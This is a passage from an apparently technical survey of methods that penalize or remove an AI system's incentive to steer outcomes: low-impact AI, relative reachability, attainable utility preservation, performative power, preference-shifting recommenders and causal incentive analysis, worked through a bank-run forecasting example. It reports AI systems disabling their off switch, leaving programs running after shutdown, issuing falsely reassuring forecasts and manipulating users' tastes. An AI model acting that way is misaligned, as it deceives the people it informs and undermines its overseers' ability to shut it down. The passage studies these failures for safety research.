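The weight sets the size of the penalty for a given amount of influence. In the original bank run, if distance is the absolute change in the chance of a run, a weight of 0.2 moves the best report from 0 to 0.1 and shrinks its influence from −0.12 to −0.08.

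Most early work on these choices concerned agents that act in the world, such as robots, so its measures need some adapting to apply to a predictor.

### Low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted to make a powerful AI safe even if its goal was as crude as "make paperclips". They gave it the objective

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact on the world, and μ does the job of λ. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success could pay for an enormous impact.

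Their baseline is a world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the "on" signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Blocking the signal resembles an erasure, but it removes the whole system instead of one forecast.

For the variables, they propose describing the world with millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is the full list of values, X means that the AI is on and ¬X means that it is off, one possible measure is

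R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|.

The individual facts don't have to matter to anyone, because the hope is that an AI could not take over the world without disturbing many of them. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider measuring how much learning that the AI is on would change the expected value of the future under many different goals. Another of their measures is how much data an observer decades later would need to work out that the AI had been on.

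All these measures compare probabilities because Armstrong and Levinstein think a large effect should not count as high impact if nobody could have predicted it. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and ends up tipping a very close election. Any number of small events could have tipped the election, and nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would tip it.

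This penalty would penalize a newspaper's predictor for every foreseeable difference it made to the world, including changes in share prices, effects on other banks and new banking laws. That may be too strict to allow any forecast. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that even the news that an AI has done something could affect economic policy and the future of AI, so there may be no useful action with a low impact.

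One of their solutions is to exempt the AI's output message, O. They set up a backup system that sends a random message if the AI is off, and then compare worlds in which the same message went out:

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|.

The penalty still covers any influence the AI has by other routes, such as escaping from its computer. But people react to the message in both worlds, so its effect on them cancels out. A predictor's only output is a message, so the penalty exempts the influence it would use to steer. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the message can still be very dangerous.

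Later work narrowed the question to particular kinds of change, but a general definition of low impact has remained hard to find. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) describe formalizing it as "elusive".

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues treated the baseline and the distance as separate choices so they could test each one. One obvious distance, how hard it would be to return to the baseline state, reaches its maximum as soon as an agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one.

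They showed the problem in a gridworld, a simulated room made of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. The agent can take a short route that pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck forever, or a longer one that leaves the box movable. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so both receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the short one.

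Relative reachability counts how many possibilities the agent has closed off. Let R(x; s) be the reachability of state s from state x. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if s takes longer to reach, and 0 if the agent can never reach it. With x as the current state and b as the baseline state, the distance is

d(x; b) = average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so it lowers the agent's score more than the longer route does. Taking the maximum with zero means the agent is penalized for closing off possibilities but not for opening new ones.

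They also tested three baselines for measuring an agent's effects. When the baseline was the starting state, agents interfered with changes that other people were making. When it was permanent inaction, some agents undid their own useful work. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, avoided both problems. Since some effects take time, the method also simulates what would happen later if the agent did nothing more. Relative reachability with this baseline performed well in all three main environments, although the researchers chose the best weight for each environment using a measure of true performance that a real designer would not have.

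A predictor can't act on the world directly, so reachability would have to mean what its readers can still bring about. A bank that survives can still close next year, but a bank that has collapsed may never reopen. A report that makes a run more likely therefore closes off many possibilities, while one that prevents a run closes off few. The false report of 1 at the shakier bank would be penalized, but the false report of 0 at the sounder bank would incur almost no penalty. Relative reachability targets irreversible harm, so a false forecast that does no such harm can avoid the penalty.

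Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in it. A newspaper that prints a bank forecast every morning could face a similar problem. If leaving the space blank would cause a panic, a forecast that also causes one has no measured influence. A trusted policy, such as printing the long-run frequency of runs, would make a better baseline.

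### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachable states with achievable goals. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including whatever its designers really wanted. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has managed to write it down.

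Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could achieve from then on if it took action a in state s, and Qᵢ(s, ∅) is the most it could achieve if it did nothing at that step. The penalized reward is

R(s, a) − λ · [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

Because of the division, the penalty doesn't depend on the units the designer chose for the extra goals. Turner and colleagues suggest thinking of λ as the designer's view of how wrong the main reward might be.

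The extra goals in the experiments were random, yet as few as five were enough to produce cautious behavior. The full method gave the best outcome in all five test environments. An ordinary learner failed three of them by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling its off switch.

Unlike relative reachability, this method penalizes gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses. Disabling its off switch counts as a gain, because the agent can achieve more if it stays on. Turner and colleagues found that the agent disabled the switch when they penalized only losses, but left it alone when they penalized any change.

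Gains in power matter for predictors too. Suppose a dramatic forecast makes the newspaper famous, so that more depositors act on its later forecasts. No bank has failed and no outcome has become unreachable, so relative reachability would not penalize the forecast. But the predictor can now affect events much more, and attainable utility preservation would penalize that gain.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the method to language-model agents. It replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for a cautious default. The penalty's weight rises after bad outcomes and falls after good ones.

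Overman and Bayati tested this penalty on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games that track unethical behavior. It substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving the agent's reward, and the violation rate came close to the researchers' target. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims.

For a predictor, the overseers could compare publishing a forecast with publishing a cautious default. They would not need to agree on what makes a forecast good. But because the penalty uses absolute differences, a forecast that every overseer considered much better than the default would also be penalized heavily.

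### Performative power

In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) started from prediction rather than robots. They wanted to measure how far a digital platform can steer its users, partly to help regulators enforce competition law.

Let z(u) be some data about person u under current conditions, and let z_f(u) be what the data would be if the firm used predictor f. Performative power is

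P = max over f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

An investigator chooses the people, the data and the distance. For a video site, the people could be creators, and the data could be the length and type of their videos. Or the people could be viewers, and the data could be the hours they spend watching radical content. For creators, the distance might reflect how much it costs them to change their videos, or how much the changes harm viewers.

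Because P takes a maximum, it measures the largest effect a firm could have, regardless of what the firm actually does. A designer who wanted an influence penalty could drop the maximum and penalize each predictor for its own average effect. Opposite effects on different people would not cancel out, because the formula compares each person with the same person under other conditions.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm's performative power, P, limits how much it can gain by steering. A predictor that only learns from current data has an expected loss at most 4LP above that of the best possible steering predictor, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering.

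For larger values of P, the limit can be too loose to be useful. In the bank run, a report of 1 raises the chance of a run by 0.28, so P is at least 0.28. L is 1 for squared loss, so the limit is at least 1.12. The actual gain from steering is 0.03, and squared loss can never exceed 1.

Performative power also depends on how many people a predictor reaches. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a traffic service with millions of users can reshape traffic, and that a new competitor would have less effect. A penalty on performative power would therefore be larger for a popular service than for an obscure one making the same forecast. Hardt and colleagues found that competition reduced each firm's power to zero in a simple model of two firms offering identical services.

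Investigators can measure this kind of influence without fully understanding a market, because the effect of any one change a firm could make gives a lower limit on its power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a shopping-comparison site that gets visitors from Google. Online experiments found that consistently moving the top search result down could distort its traffic by as much as 66%. If the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, 80% of the site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two, then Google could influence about 30% of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, using the smaller effect for both positions).

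### A recommender that pays for changing its users' tastes

Carroll and colleagues went furthest in penalizing measured influence in a system that depends on predicting people. A recommender gets more engagement if it correctly predicts what its users will like, but it can also get more by changing users to make them easier to please.

They tested their method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. Each user's taste and each item's content are represented as directions on a circle, and the closer the two directions are, the more the user enjoys the item. The users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Their choices are less random when their tastes are near 80 degrees, and much less random near 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their tastes there. As users see more of one kind of content, they come to expect it and tend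 to adopt tastes that suit what they expect.

With random recommendations, users mostly drifted toward 80 degrees. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed them the other way and concentrated them in one small region. A recommender that considered only the next step had a similar but weaker effect.

**Estimating the change.** A real company sees what its users click on, but not what they like. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate a user's current taste, using records of what users had seen and chosen. A fixed formula converts that estimate into a probability for each available choice. Training improves the estimates by comparing these probabilities with the user's actual choices.

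The researchers can then simulate a new recommender before anyone uses it. The recommender offers some items, the network predicts which the user will choose, and that choice becomes part of the user's history for the next step. The penalty also requires estimating how the same user would have changed under a different recommender. One network estimates the user's initial taste from their later choices, and another simulates forward from that taste.

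The method relies on knowing the formula that links taste to choice. When the researchers deliberately used a somewhat inaccurate formula, the estimates of users' tastes stayed close to the best possible.

To define a safe change in a user's taste, Carroll and colleagues choose two reference cases that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect. They don't try to say which tastes are good. In the first case, the user's taste never changes. In the second, it changes as it would under random recommendations, which they call a natural preference shift. These cases correspond to a starting-state baseline and a rough version of an inaction baseline.

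To measure the distance from a safe case, they take the items that a user chose and compare how much the user enjoyed them with how much the same user would have enjoyed them with the safe tastes:

D = sum over time of E[enjoyment with actual tastes − enjoyment with safe tastes].

D is large if a recommender has taught people to enjoy things that they would not otherwise have liked.

**Adding the penalty.** Let G be total engagement with the user's actual tastes, G₀ the engagement the same items would have produced with the user's initial tastes, and Gₙ the engagement they would have produced with naturally shifted tastes. With weights λ₀ and λₙ on the two distances, the recommender maximizes

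G − λ₀(G − G₀) − λₙ(G − Gₙ) = (1 − λ₀ − λₙ)G + λ₀G₀ + λₙGₙ.

The penalized recommender therefore optimizes for three versions of each user at once. Carroll and colleagues weighted all three equally, which is the same as setting both penalty weights to one third.

The first set of results comes from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users, with the researchers using the users' true dynamics to calculate the penalty:

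| Recommender | Actual tastes (G) | Initial tastes (G₀) | Natural tastes (Gₙ) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its users came to choose things that would not have appealed to them at all at the start. With the penalty, the items they chose would have suited their initial tastes well, and their tastes stayed visibly closer to both reference cases. This is better evidence for the penalty than the higher sum, which the penalized recommender was designed to maximize.

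Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. The penalized long-term recommender also scored higher when judged by users' initial tastes than by their actual ones, so its measured distance from the initial tastes was negative and the penalty became a bonus. A recommender can get that bonus by offering people what they used to like instead of what they like now.

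A real company would have to use its learned model of users both to train the recommender and to calculate the penalty. Carroll and colleagues also tested this setup, and the penalty still worked. On the true measure, the penalized long-term recommender had a sum of 15.52, compared with 3.36 without a penalty. Engagement was lower, at 5.48 compared with 6.40.

The learned model also ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it greatly overestimated the unpenalized one's sum, at 7.17 instead of 3.36. It estimated that the users' choices would have produced an engagement of 1.48 with naturally shifted tastes, when the true figure was −1.83. The model underestimated influence most for the recommender that had the most harmful influence.

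## Does the incentive disappear or only get smaller?

The counterfactual cut removes the incentive to steer. Some penalties also remove it, while others only make it smaller, as the bank run example shows.

### The bank run under each remedy

The bank has a 0.3 chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast, and a 0.18 + 0.4p chance if people read a forecast of p. With the ordinary squared loss, the predictor minimizes its expected loss by forecasting 0.

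With the cut, the best report is exactly 0.3, with no weight to set.

With a penalty on the square of the influence, the predictor minimizes

0.18 + 0.04p + 0.2p² + λ(0.4(p − 0.3))².

The slope of this curve is zero at

p = (0.096λ − 0.04) / (0.4 + 0.32λ),

which is the best report unless it is negative, in which case the best report is 0. Once λ is above about 0.42, the best report falls short of 0.3 by 0.5/(λ + 1.25). This shortfall shrinks as the weight grows, but no finite weight brings it to zero.

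With a penalty on the absolute size of the influence, λ × 0.4|p − 0.3|, the best report is 0 until λ reaches 0.1. It then rises as λ − 0.1 until λ reaches 0.4, and stays at exactly 0.3 for any larger λ.

| Penalty weight λ | Best report, squared penalty | Resulting chance of a run | Best report, absolute penalty | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
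| 0.4 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.211 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.256 | 0.282 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

With the same weight λ, an influence of 0.12 incurs a penalty of 0.12λ in the absolute version but only 0.0144λ in the squared version. Increasing the weight on the squared penalty would not make the two versions equivalent, because they differ in the shape of the penalty near the honest report.

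Suppose the predictor lowers its report from 0.3 by a tiny amount t. Its ordinary loss falls by about 0.16t. The squared penalty adds 0.16λt², which is smaller than the gain if t is small enough, so a little steering always lowers the total loss. The absolute penalty adds 0.4λt, which shrinks only in proportion to t, so once λ reaches 0.4 it cancels or exceeds the gain for every t.

The same contrast is standard in constrained optimization. Zhou and Lange (2011), in *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation*, explain that squared penalties recover the constrained solution only as the weight goes to infinity, while absolute-value penalties recover it at a finite weight. Dolgopolik (2018), in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions*, gives the general reason. A penalty with a kink at its lowest point can offset the slope of the loss there, but a smooth penalty can't because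 it is flat at that point.

Dolgopolik also states that, for both shapes, raising the weight never increases the penalized quantity at the optimum, and that this quantity tends to zero as the weight grows. This assumes that a best choice exists at each weight and that some choice incurs no penalty. If every forecast would alarm depositors more than silence does, no weight can bring the influence to zero.

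### How heavy the penalty has to be

Dolgopolik gives a formula for the threshold. For each report that has some influence, the formula takes the amount by which the report improves on the loss of the best influence-free report and divides it by the report's influence. The threshold is the upper limit of these ratios, which is the most the predictor can gain per unit of influence.

In the bank run, the influence-free report is 0.3, with a loss of 0.21. A report of 0 has a loss of 0.18 and an influence of 0.12, so it lowers the loss by 0.03/0.12 = 0.25 per unit of influence. A report of 0.2 lowers it by 0.014/0.04 = 0.35 per unit. This ratio rises toward 0.4 as the report approaches 0.3, so the threshold is 0.4.

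If depositors react twice as strongly, the chance of a run is 0.06 + 0.8p. A report of 0.3 still leaves the chance at 0.3. But a report of 0 now has a loss of only 0.06 and an influence of 0.24, so it gains 0.15/0.24 = 0.625 per unit of influence. Reports just below 0.3 still gain only about 0.4 per unit, so the threshold is 0.625.

At a weight of 0.5, the honest report now has a lower penalized loss than any report close to it, but its loss of 0.21 is still higher than the 0.18 for a report of 0. A training method that made small adjustments from the honest report would stay there, while a system that compared all possible reports would choose 0. Dolgopolik proves that when the loss and the penalty are both convex (their curves never bend downward), beating all alternatives takes the same weight as beating nearby ones. This bank's loss is not convex, unlike the original bank's.

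The best report for this bank also jumps, from 0 for every weight below 0.625 to 0.3 for every weight above it. A designer who would accept an influence of up to 0.05 can't get that result from any weight on the absolute penalty. A squared penalty with a weight of about 4.9 would produce it, because the squared term adds enough curvature to make the objective convex.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same kind of jump in deep learning. In their one-variable example, every fixed weight but one gives either a solution that ignores the required limit or one that goes further than the limit requires and performs much worse. At the remaining weight, the two solutions tie. They also object more broadly that a weight sets a rate of exchange, while designers usually have a target level in mind. In one experiment, they aimed to remove half of a neural network's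 connections and needed seven training runs to find an acceptable weight.

They recommend stating the limit directly and letting the weight adjust during training, so that it rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while the system is below it. They exempt classical penalty methods from their criticism, because those penalize only violations of a limit. An absolute penalty on all influence is one of these methods if the limit is zero, but if a designer wants to allow some influence, the criticism applies in full.

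For squared loss, a penalty weight of 1 is always enough to remove the incentive to steer, provided that the designer measures influence accurately and that, as in these examples, reporting the unread chance leaves that chance unchanged. Steering can reduce the expected loss only by making the outcome more predictable, and the unpredictability q(1 − q) never falls by more than the distance q moves, which is the size of the penalty at a weight of 1.

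Under the logarithmic score, the required weight has no such ceiling. If the unread chance b is below one half, the weight must be at least ln((1 − b)/b). This minimum is 0.85 when b is 0.3, 4.6 when b is one in a hundred, and 13.8 when b is one in a million. No single weight on the change in probability is large enough for every rare event a system might forecast.

The threshold also rises if the designer measures only part of the influence. Measuring only half of it doubles the threshold, to 0.8 for the original bank and 1.25 for the bank with stronger reactions. A designer who chose a weight of 0.5 for the original bank, expecting a report of 0.3, would then get a report of 0.15.

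Even above the threshold, the penalty guarantees that the forecast has no influence, but not that it is honest. In the bank run, the forecast with no influence happens to be honest too. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company makes 6 if nobody sees the forecast and 4.2 + 0.6p if people see a forecast of p. The only forecast with no influence is 3, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 3 = 6. With squared loss and an absolute penalty, 3 becomes the best-scoring forecast once λ reaches 4. The company then makes 6, as it would have if nobody had seen a forecast, so the forecast is wrong by 3.

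### Incentives to control and incentives to have an impact

These examples show which report scores best, but they don't define a predictor's incentive to steer. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives definitions that distinguish influence as a means to an end from influence of any kind.

The first is the instrumental control incentive, which *Agent Incentives* introduced. It refines a simpler definition that also counted variables a system would benefit from controlling but can't. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out that under the simpler definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could cause this. Similarly, the newspaper's predictor might score better if the bank's finances were excellent or hopeless, but its report can't change last year's accounts.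 Carey and colleagues therefore count only variables that the system's decision can affect.

The definition uses a thought experiment:

1. Take the system's best decision and leave it in place.
2. Choose a variable W and an alternative decision d.
3. Give W the value it would have had under d, and change nothing else except what follows from W.
4. See whether the expected score changes.

If U is the score and W_d is the value of W under d, there is an instrumental control incentive on W when

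E[U with W set to W_d] ≠ E[U]

for every optimal policy, given what the system has observed.

With the ordinary loss, the newspaper's best report is 0, and its expected loss is 0.18. If the report stayed at 0 but the chance of a run were 0.3, as it would be after a report of 0.3, the expected loss would rise to 0.30. The newspaper therefore benefits from its effect on the run, so it has an instrumental control incentive.

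The cut removes the instrumental control incentive. The expected loss uses the run that would have happened if nobody had read the report, so changing whether the actual run happens does not affect that loss.

A quicker test is to check the causal diagram. The cut removes the chain of arrows from the report through the run to the score, so the incentive disappears whatever the numbers are.

If the chain is there, the diagram can't show whether the predictor has an incentive to steer the outcome. For example, suppose a bank's chance of a run is 0.5 if nobody reads the forecast and 0.3 + 0.4p if people read a forecast of p. Its diagram has the same arrows as before, but the best report is 0.5, which gives a squared loss of 0.25 whether or not the run happens, so the predictor has nothing to gain from changing the outcome. Carey acknowledges that the diagrams can rule an incentive out but can't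 show that one is present or how strong it is.

Carey's second definition, the impact incentive, covers side effects as well. It compares the value of W under a policy π with its value under a baseline policy π′, using some measure of distance δ. There is an impact incentive if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W under π, W under π′)] > c,

where c is a threshold that the analyst chooses. It doesn't matter whether moving W helped the score.

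The test on the diagram is correspondingly weaker. An impact incentive is possible if the decision affects both the variable and the score, even by separate routes. If the decision doesn't affect the score, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so there is no impact incentive.

The company example shows an impact incentive without an instrumental control incentive. With the cut, the only optimal forecast is 6, so every optimal policy moves the profit by 1.8 compared with silence. The score would be the same if the profit had stayed at 6, so the predictor isn't moving the profit as a means to anything. The cut leaves separate arrows from the forecast to the profit and to the score.

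A penalty targets this second quantity. Carey observes that the policy with the best total has the smallest impact, as measured by δ, of any policy with the same expected score before the penalty. If another policy had the same expected score and a smaller impact, its penalty would be smaller and its total would be better.

In the thesis, the penalized objective is U + λδ, where the system maximizes the utility U. With a positive λ, this rewards distance from the baseline. Carey describes the aim as keeping the variable close to its baseline, so the intended objective is U − λδ. The plus sign is right when the system minimizes a loss, as in the bank run.

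### The incentive that a penalty creates

Adding a penalty also adds an arrow to the diagram, because the run now affects the measured distance from the baseline, and that distance affects the score. As Carey notes, this creates a new instrumental control incentive on the variable the designer wanted to protect. The system now has a reason to keep that variable near the baseline.

In the original bank run with an absolute penalty and λ = 1, the best report is 0.3 and the total loss is 0.21. If the report stayed at 0.3 but the chance of a run were 0.18, as it would be after a report of 0, the ordinary loss would fall to 0.162 because fewer runs would happen. The penalty would rise from 0 to 0.12, bringing the total loss to 0.282.

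The predictor still has its original reason to steer, since a calmer bank would reduce its ordinary loss by 0.048, but the penalty outweighs that reduction. At λ = 0.4, the penalty for the same change is also 0.048, so the two cancel.

How much this new incentive matters depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the chance of a run when nobody reads the forecast, keeping the chance at the baseline means leaving it unchanged. Suppose instead that the designer fixes the baseline at last month's chance of 0.2, and bad loans have since raised the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast to 0.3. The penalty is then λ|0.18 + 0.4p − 0.2|, which is zero at p = 0.05. For every weight λ of 0.15 or more, the predictor's best report is exactly 0.05. The penalty gives the predictor a reason to publish a falsely reassuring forecast, because that brings the chance of a run back down to 0.2.

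Some designers might want this. Carey gives the example of a recommender on a site where politically motivated creators are pushing users toward extremism. If the designer has a clear idea of how users' opinions should develop, a penalty can give the recommender a reason to suppress such content, whereas scoring it as if it had no influence would give it no reason to resist the creators. But the penalty has this effect only if its baseline excludes the creators' effect. If the baseline is what would have happened without the recommender, and the creators would have had the same effect in that case, the penalty gives the recommender no reason to counter them.

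### Absent incentives, balanced incentives and unchanged behavior

A predictor that reports 0.3 might have no incentive to steer, or it might have an incentive that a penalty cancels or outweighs. Both cases can produce the same report until conditions change. Suppose a designer uses an absolute penalty with a weight of 0.5, and depositors then start reacting twice as strongly. The best report drops from 0.3 to 0, whereas it would stay at 0.3 if the predictor were scored as if it had no influence.

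Researchers who study how to shut down AI systems make a similar distinction. A system that gets more reward by continuing to run has a reason to prevent people from telling it to stop. Carey compares two ways to remove that reason. In "utility indifference", designers give the system a finely tuned compensating reward if people tell it to stop. In "causal indifference", they score the system as if its actions had no effect on whether people tell it to stop.

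In Carey's analysis, utility indifference and causal indifference both remove the instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction, but they can lead to different behavior. Utility indifference gives a system no reason to make sure it can shut down, so it may create other programs that keep running after it does. Causal indifference gives the system a reason to prepare for shutdown, because its objective always includes the case in which the instruction arrives.

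A variable can still change after the incentive to influence it is removed. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns it 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent could push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective, which scores its choices as if the person stayed on the path, takes the long one.

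They then make the agent choose at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. When that happens, it takes the short path on its next deliberate move, even though it never has a reason to push anyone in. In a separate simulation of a recommender, Farquhar and colleagues found that users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were completely random.

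A predictor can also look innocent while it has an incentive to steer. Repeatedly retraining the newspaper's predictor on past frequencies brings it to the honest report of 0.3, even though a report of 0 would score better. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behavior imperfectly and assumes that a system is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. A diagram can show that optimal behavior will not include steering for the sake of the score, but not what a half-trained system will do.

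The cut can also be incomplete. Suppose the newspaper publishes a forecast every day and its predictor is trained on the sum of its daily scores. Today's forecast may worry depositors for a week. Even if tomorrow's score uses the run that would have happened had nobody read tomorrow's forecast, today's forecast can still affect that score through depositors' fears, because people did read it. To remove this influence, the designer must score each day separately or use a baseline in which nobody read the earlier forecasts either.

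Carey shows that incentives in such sequences can depend on what the system does at other times. In the thesis's example, a lock opens only if both digits are 9, so someone has a reason to control the second digit only if they entered 9 for the first. But if we treat every other decision as an ordinary event and find no chain from the one that remains, there is no incentive at that decision, whatever the system does elsewhere.

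Some methods in the counterfactual family only weaken the incentive, even when they work as designed. Farquhar and colleagues discuss "context swapping", in which developers keep moving recommenders between groups of users so that none benefits from the changes it causes. Each recommender returns to the same group after a fixed number of rounds, so it can still gain something from having changed that group's tastes.

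### Where the agent begins and ends

All these verdicts depend on what counts as the agent. Carey illustrates this with an example from Paul Christiano about Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method. A Q-learner estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation and takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose the action changes the world's next state, and the reward depends on that state. If the agent is the whole Q-learner, its goal is the reward, so it can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. This fits the usual view that such systems can benefit from shaping their future surroundings.

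Now suppose the agent is only the part of the program that compares the estimates and picks the highest. Its goal is a high estimate, and the estimate depends only on the current situation and the action. The next state isn't on the path from the action to that goal, so the agent's effect on it counts as a side effect. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive over the next state, although the program and its behavior are unchanged. Carey warns that a harmful influence on the next state could still be finely tuned to the system's objective.

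The newspaper could use a table that records the average loss after each report, and a rule that publishes the report with the lowest average. With the ordinary loss, the average is 0.18 for a report of 0 and 0.21 for a report of 0.3, so the rule picks 0. The rule itself only compares the averages and takes no account of the run, but the average for a report of 0 is low because that report makes runs less likely. Together, the rule and the process that fills the table therefore have an incentive to control the run.

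An impact incentive remains in both descriptions of the Q-learner because the action still affects the next state. Carey mentions attempts to find the boundary from the causal structure by working out which variables behave like decisions. These attempts still depend on which parts of the system the analyst treats as mechanisms and which as ordinary variables.

For the newspaper, it is safer to draw the boundary around everything that responds to past outcomes, including the table and anyone who chooses between models by their record. The cut passes this test if it controls what goes into the table. When the table holds only losses from occasions when nobody read the report, the rule picks 0.3, and there is no instrumental control incentive on the actual run, wherever the analyst draws the boundary.

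## Is the harm in deliberate influence or in any influence?

A predictor with no incentive to steer can still change events, and researchers disagree about whether that needs preventing. Farquhar and colleagues want to stop a system from using a delicate variable as a means to its goal, which they distinguish from trying to keep the variable constant. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, similarly distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They think removing the incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence.

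Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, worry about influence more broadly. They argue that people form their preferences partly by interacting with technology, and that no system that structures those interactions is neutral. Even asking about a preference can change the answer. For example, more people favor a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to measure and govern a system's influence on how preferences develop. If they are right, showing that a system has no incentive to manipulate anyone isn't enough.

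### What makes influence deliberate

Carey gives two tests for whether a system influenced a variable deliberately. Both compare the policy the system chose with an alternative that scores worse. Under the first test, the influence is deliberate if the alternative would do at least as well as the chosen policy, given the chosen policy's effect on the variable. Under the second, it is deliberate if the chosen policy would do as badly as the alternative, given only the alternative's effect.

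In the original bank run, a predictor that reports 0 instead of 0.3 intends, by both tests, to influence the run. The honest report would score better than a report of 0 if it calmed depositors as much, and a report of 0 would score worse than the honest report if it did not calm them. The counterfactual cut removes both this intent and the instrumental control incentive.

### Stable variables

Removing deliberate influence protects a variable only if the variable is "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by actions that aren't aimed at it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when someone presses the right spots but not when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet.

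They also compare it to software that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their work, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop a malicious user. The cut removes the motive for malice, so it suits systems that already have good protection against accidents.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and meet influences from many directions. This is only a hypothesis, and it is hard to prove that a variable is stable, though a single case of ordinary behavior causing harm can show that it is unstable. They add that the hypothesis could fail if the content that most interests a user, given their current views, is also the content that would radicalize them. A recommender would then show it even with no incentive to change anyone's views.

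Carey uses the same distinction to say when each remedy fits. Carey recommends a path-specific objective, which leaves users free to discover new interests, if the worry is that the system itself will manipulate people. Carey recommends a penalty if the designer knows how the variable should behave and wants to prevent any drift from that behavior, whatever the cause. Carey considers it an open question which variables can withstand unintentional influence.

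### Pushing someone into a river

The ice cream example from the previous section shows what the cut prevents and what it leaves alone. The agent has three actions:

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | 1 point, and the task ends | 1 point, and the task ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | 10 points, and the task ends |
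| Push the person | The person falls in the river, for 0 points | Nothing happens |

Farquhar and colleagues also calculated a corrected score, which subtracts 11 points for a push. This score represents what the designers really want, and the agents never trained on it.

| Agent | What it does | Task score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
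| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last agent's two scores differ by 0.53, which implies that it pushed someone in about one run in twenty. Those accidents are rare, so the person's position is fairly stable and the cut works well.

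Suppose that walking the long path knocked the person into the river half the time. The path-specific agent would still take it, because its score is calculated as if the person stayed on the path. An agent with an 11-point penalty for moving the person would expect to lose 4.5 points by taking the long path, so it would stay where it was. The penalty therefore also discourages accidents that the agent can foresee.

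### How selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a system could score better by doing something but its training never leads it to do so. They wanted to know which changes to training would lead a system to act on a hidden incentive.

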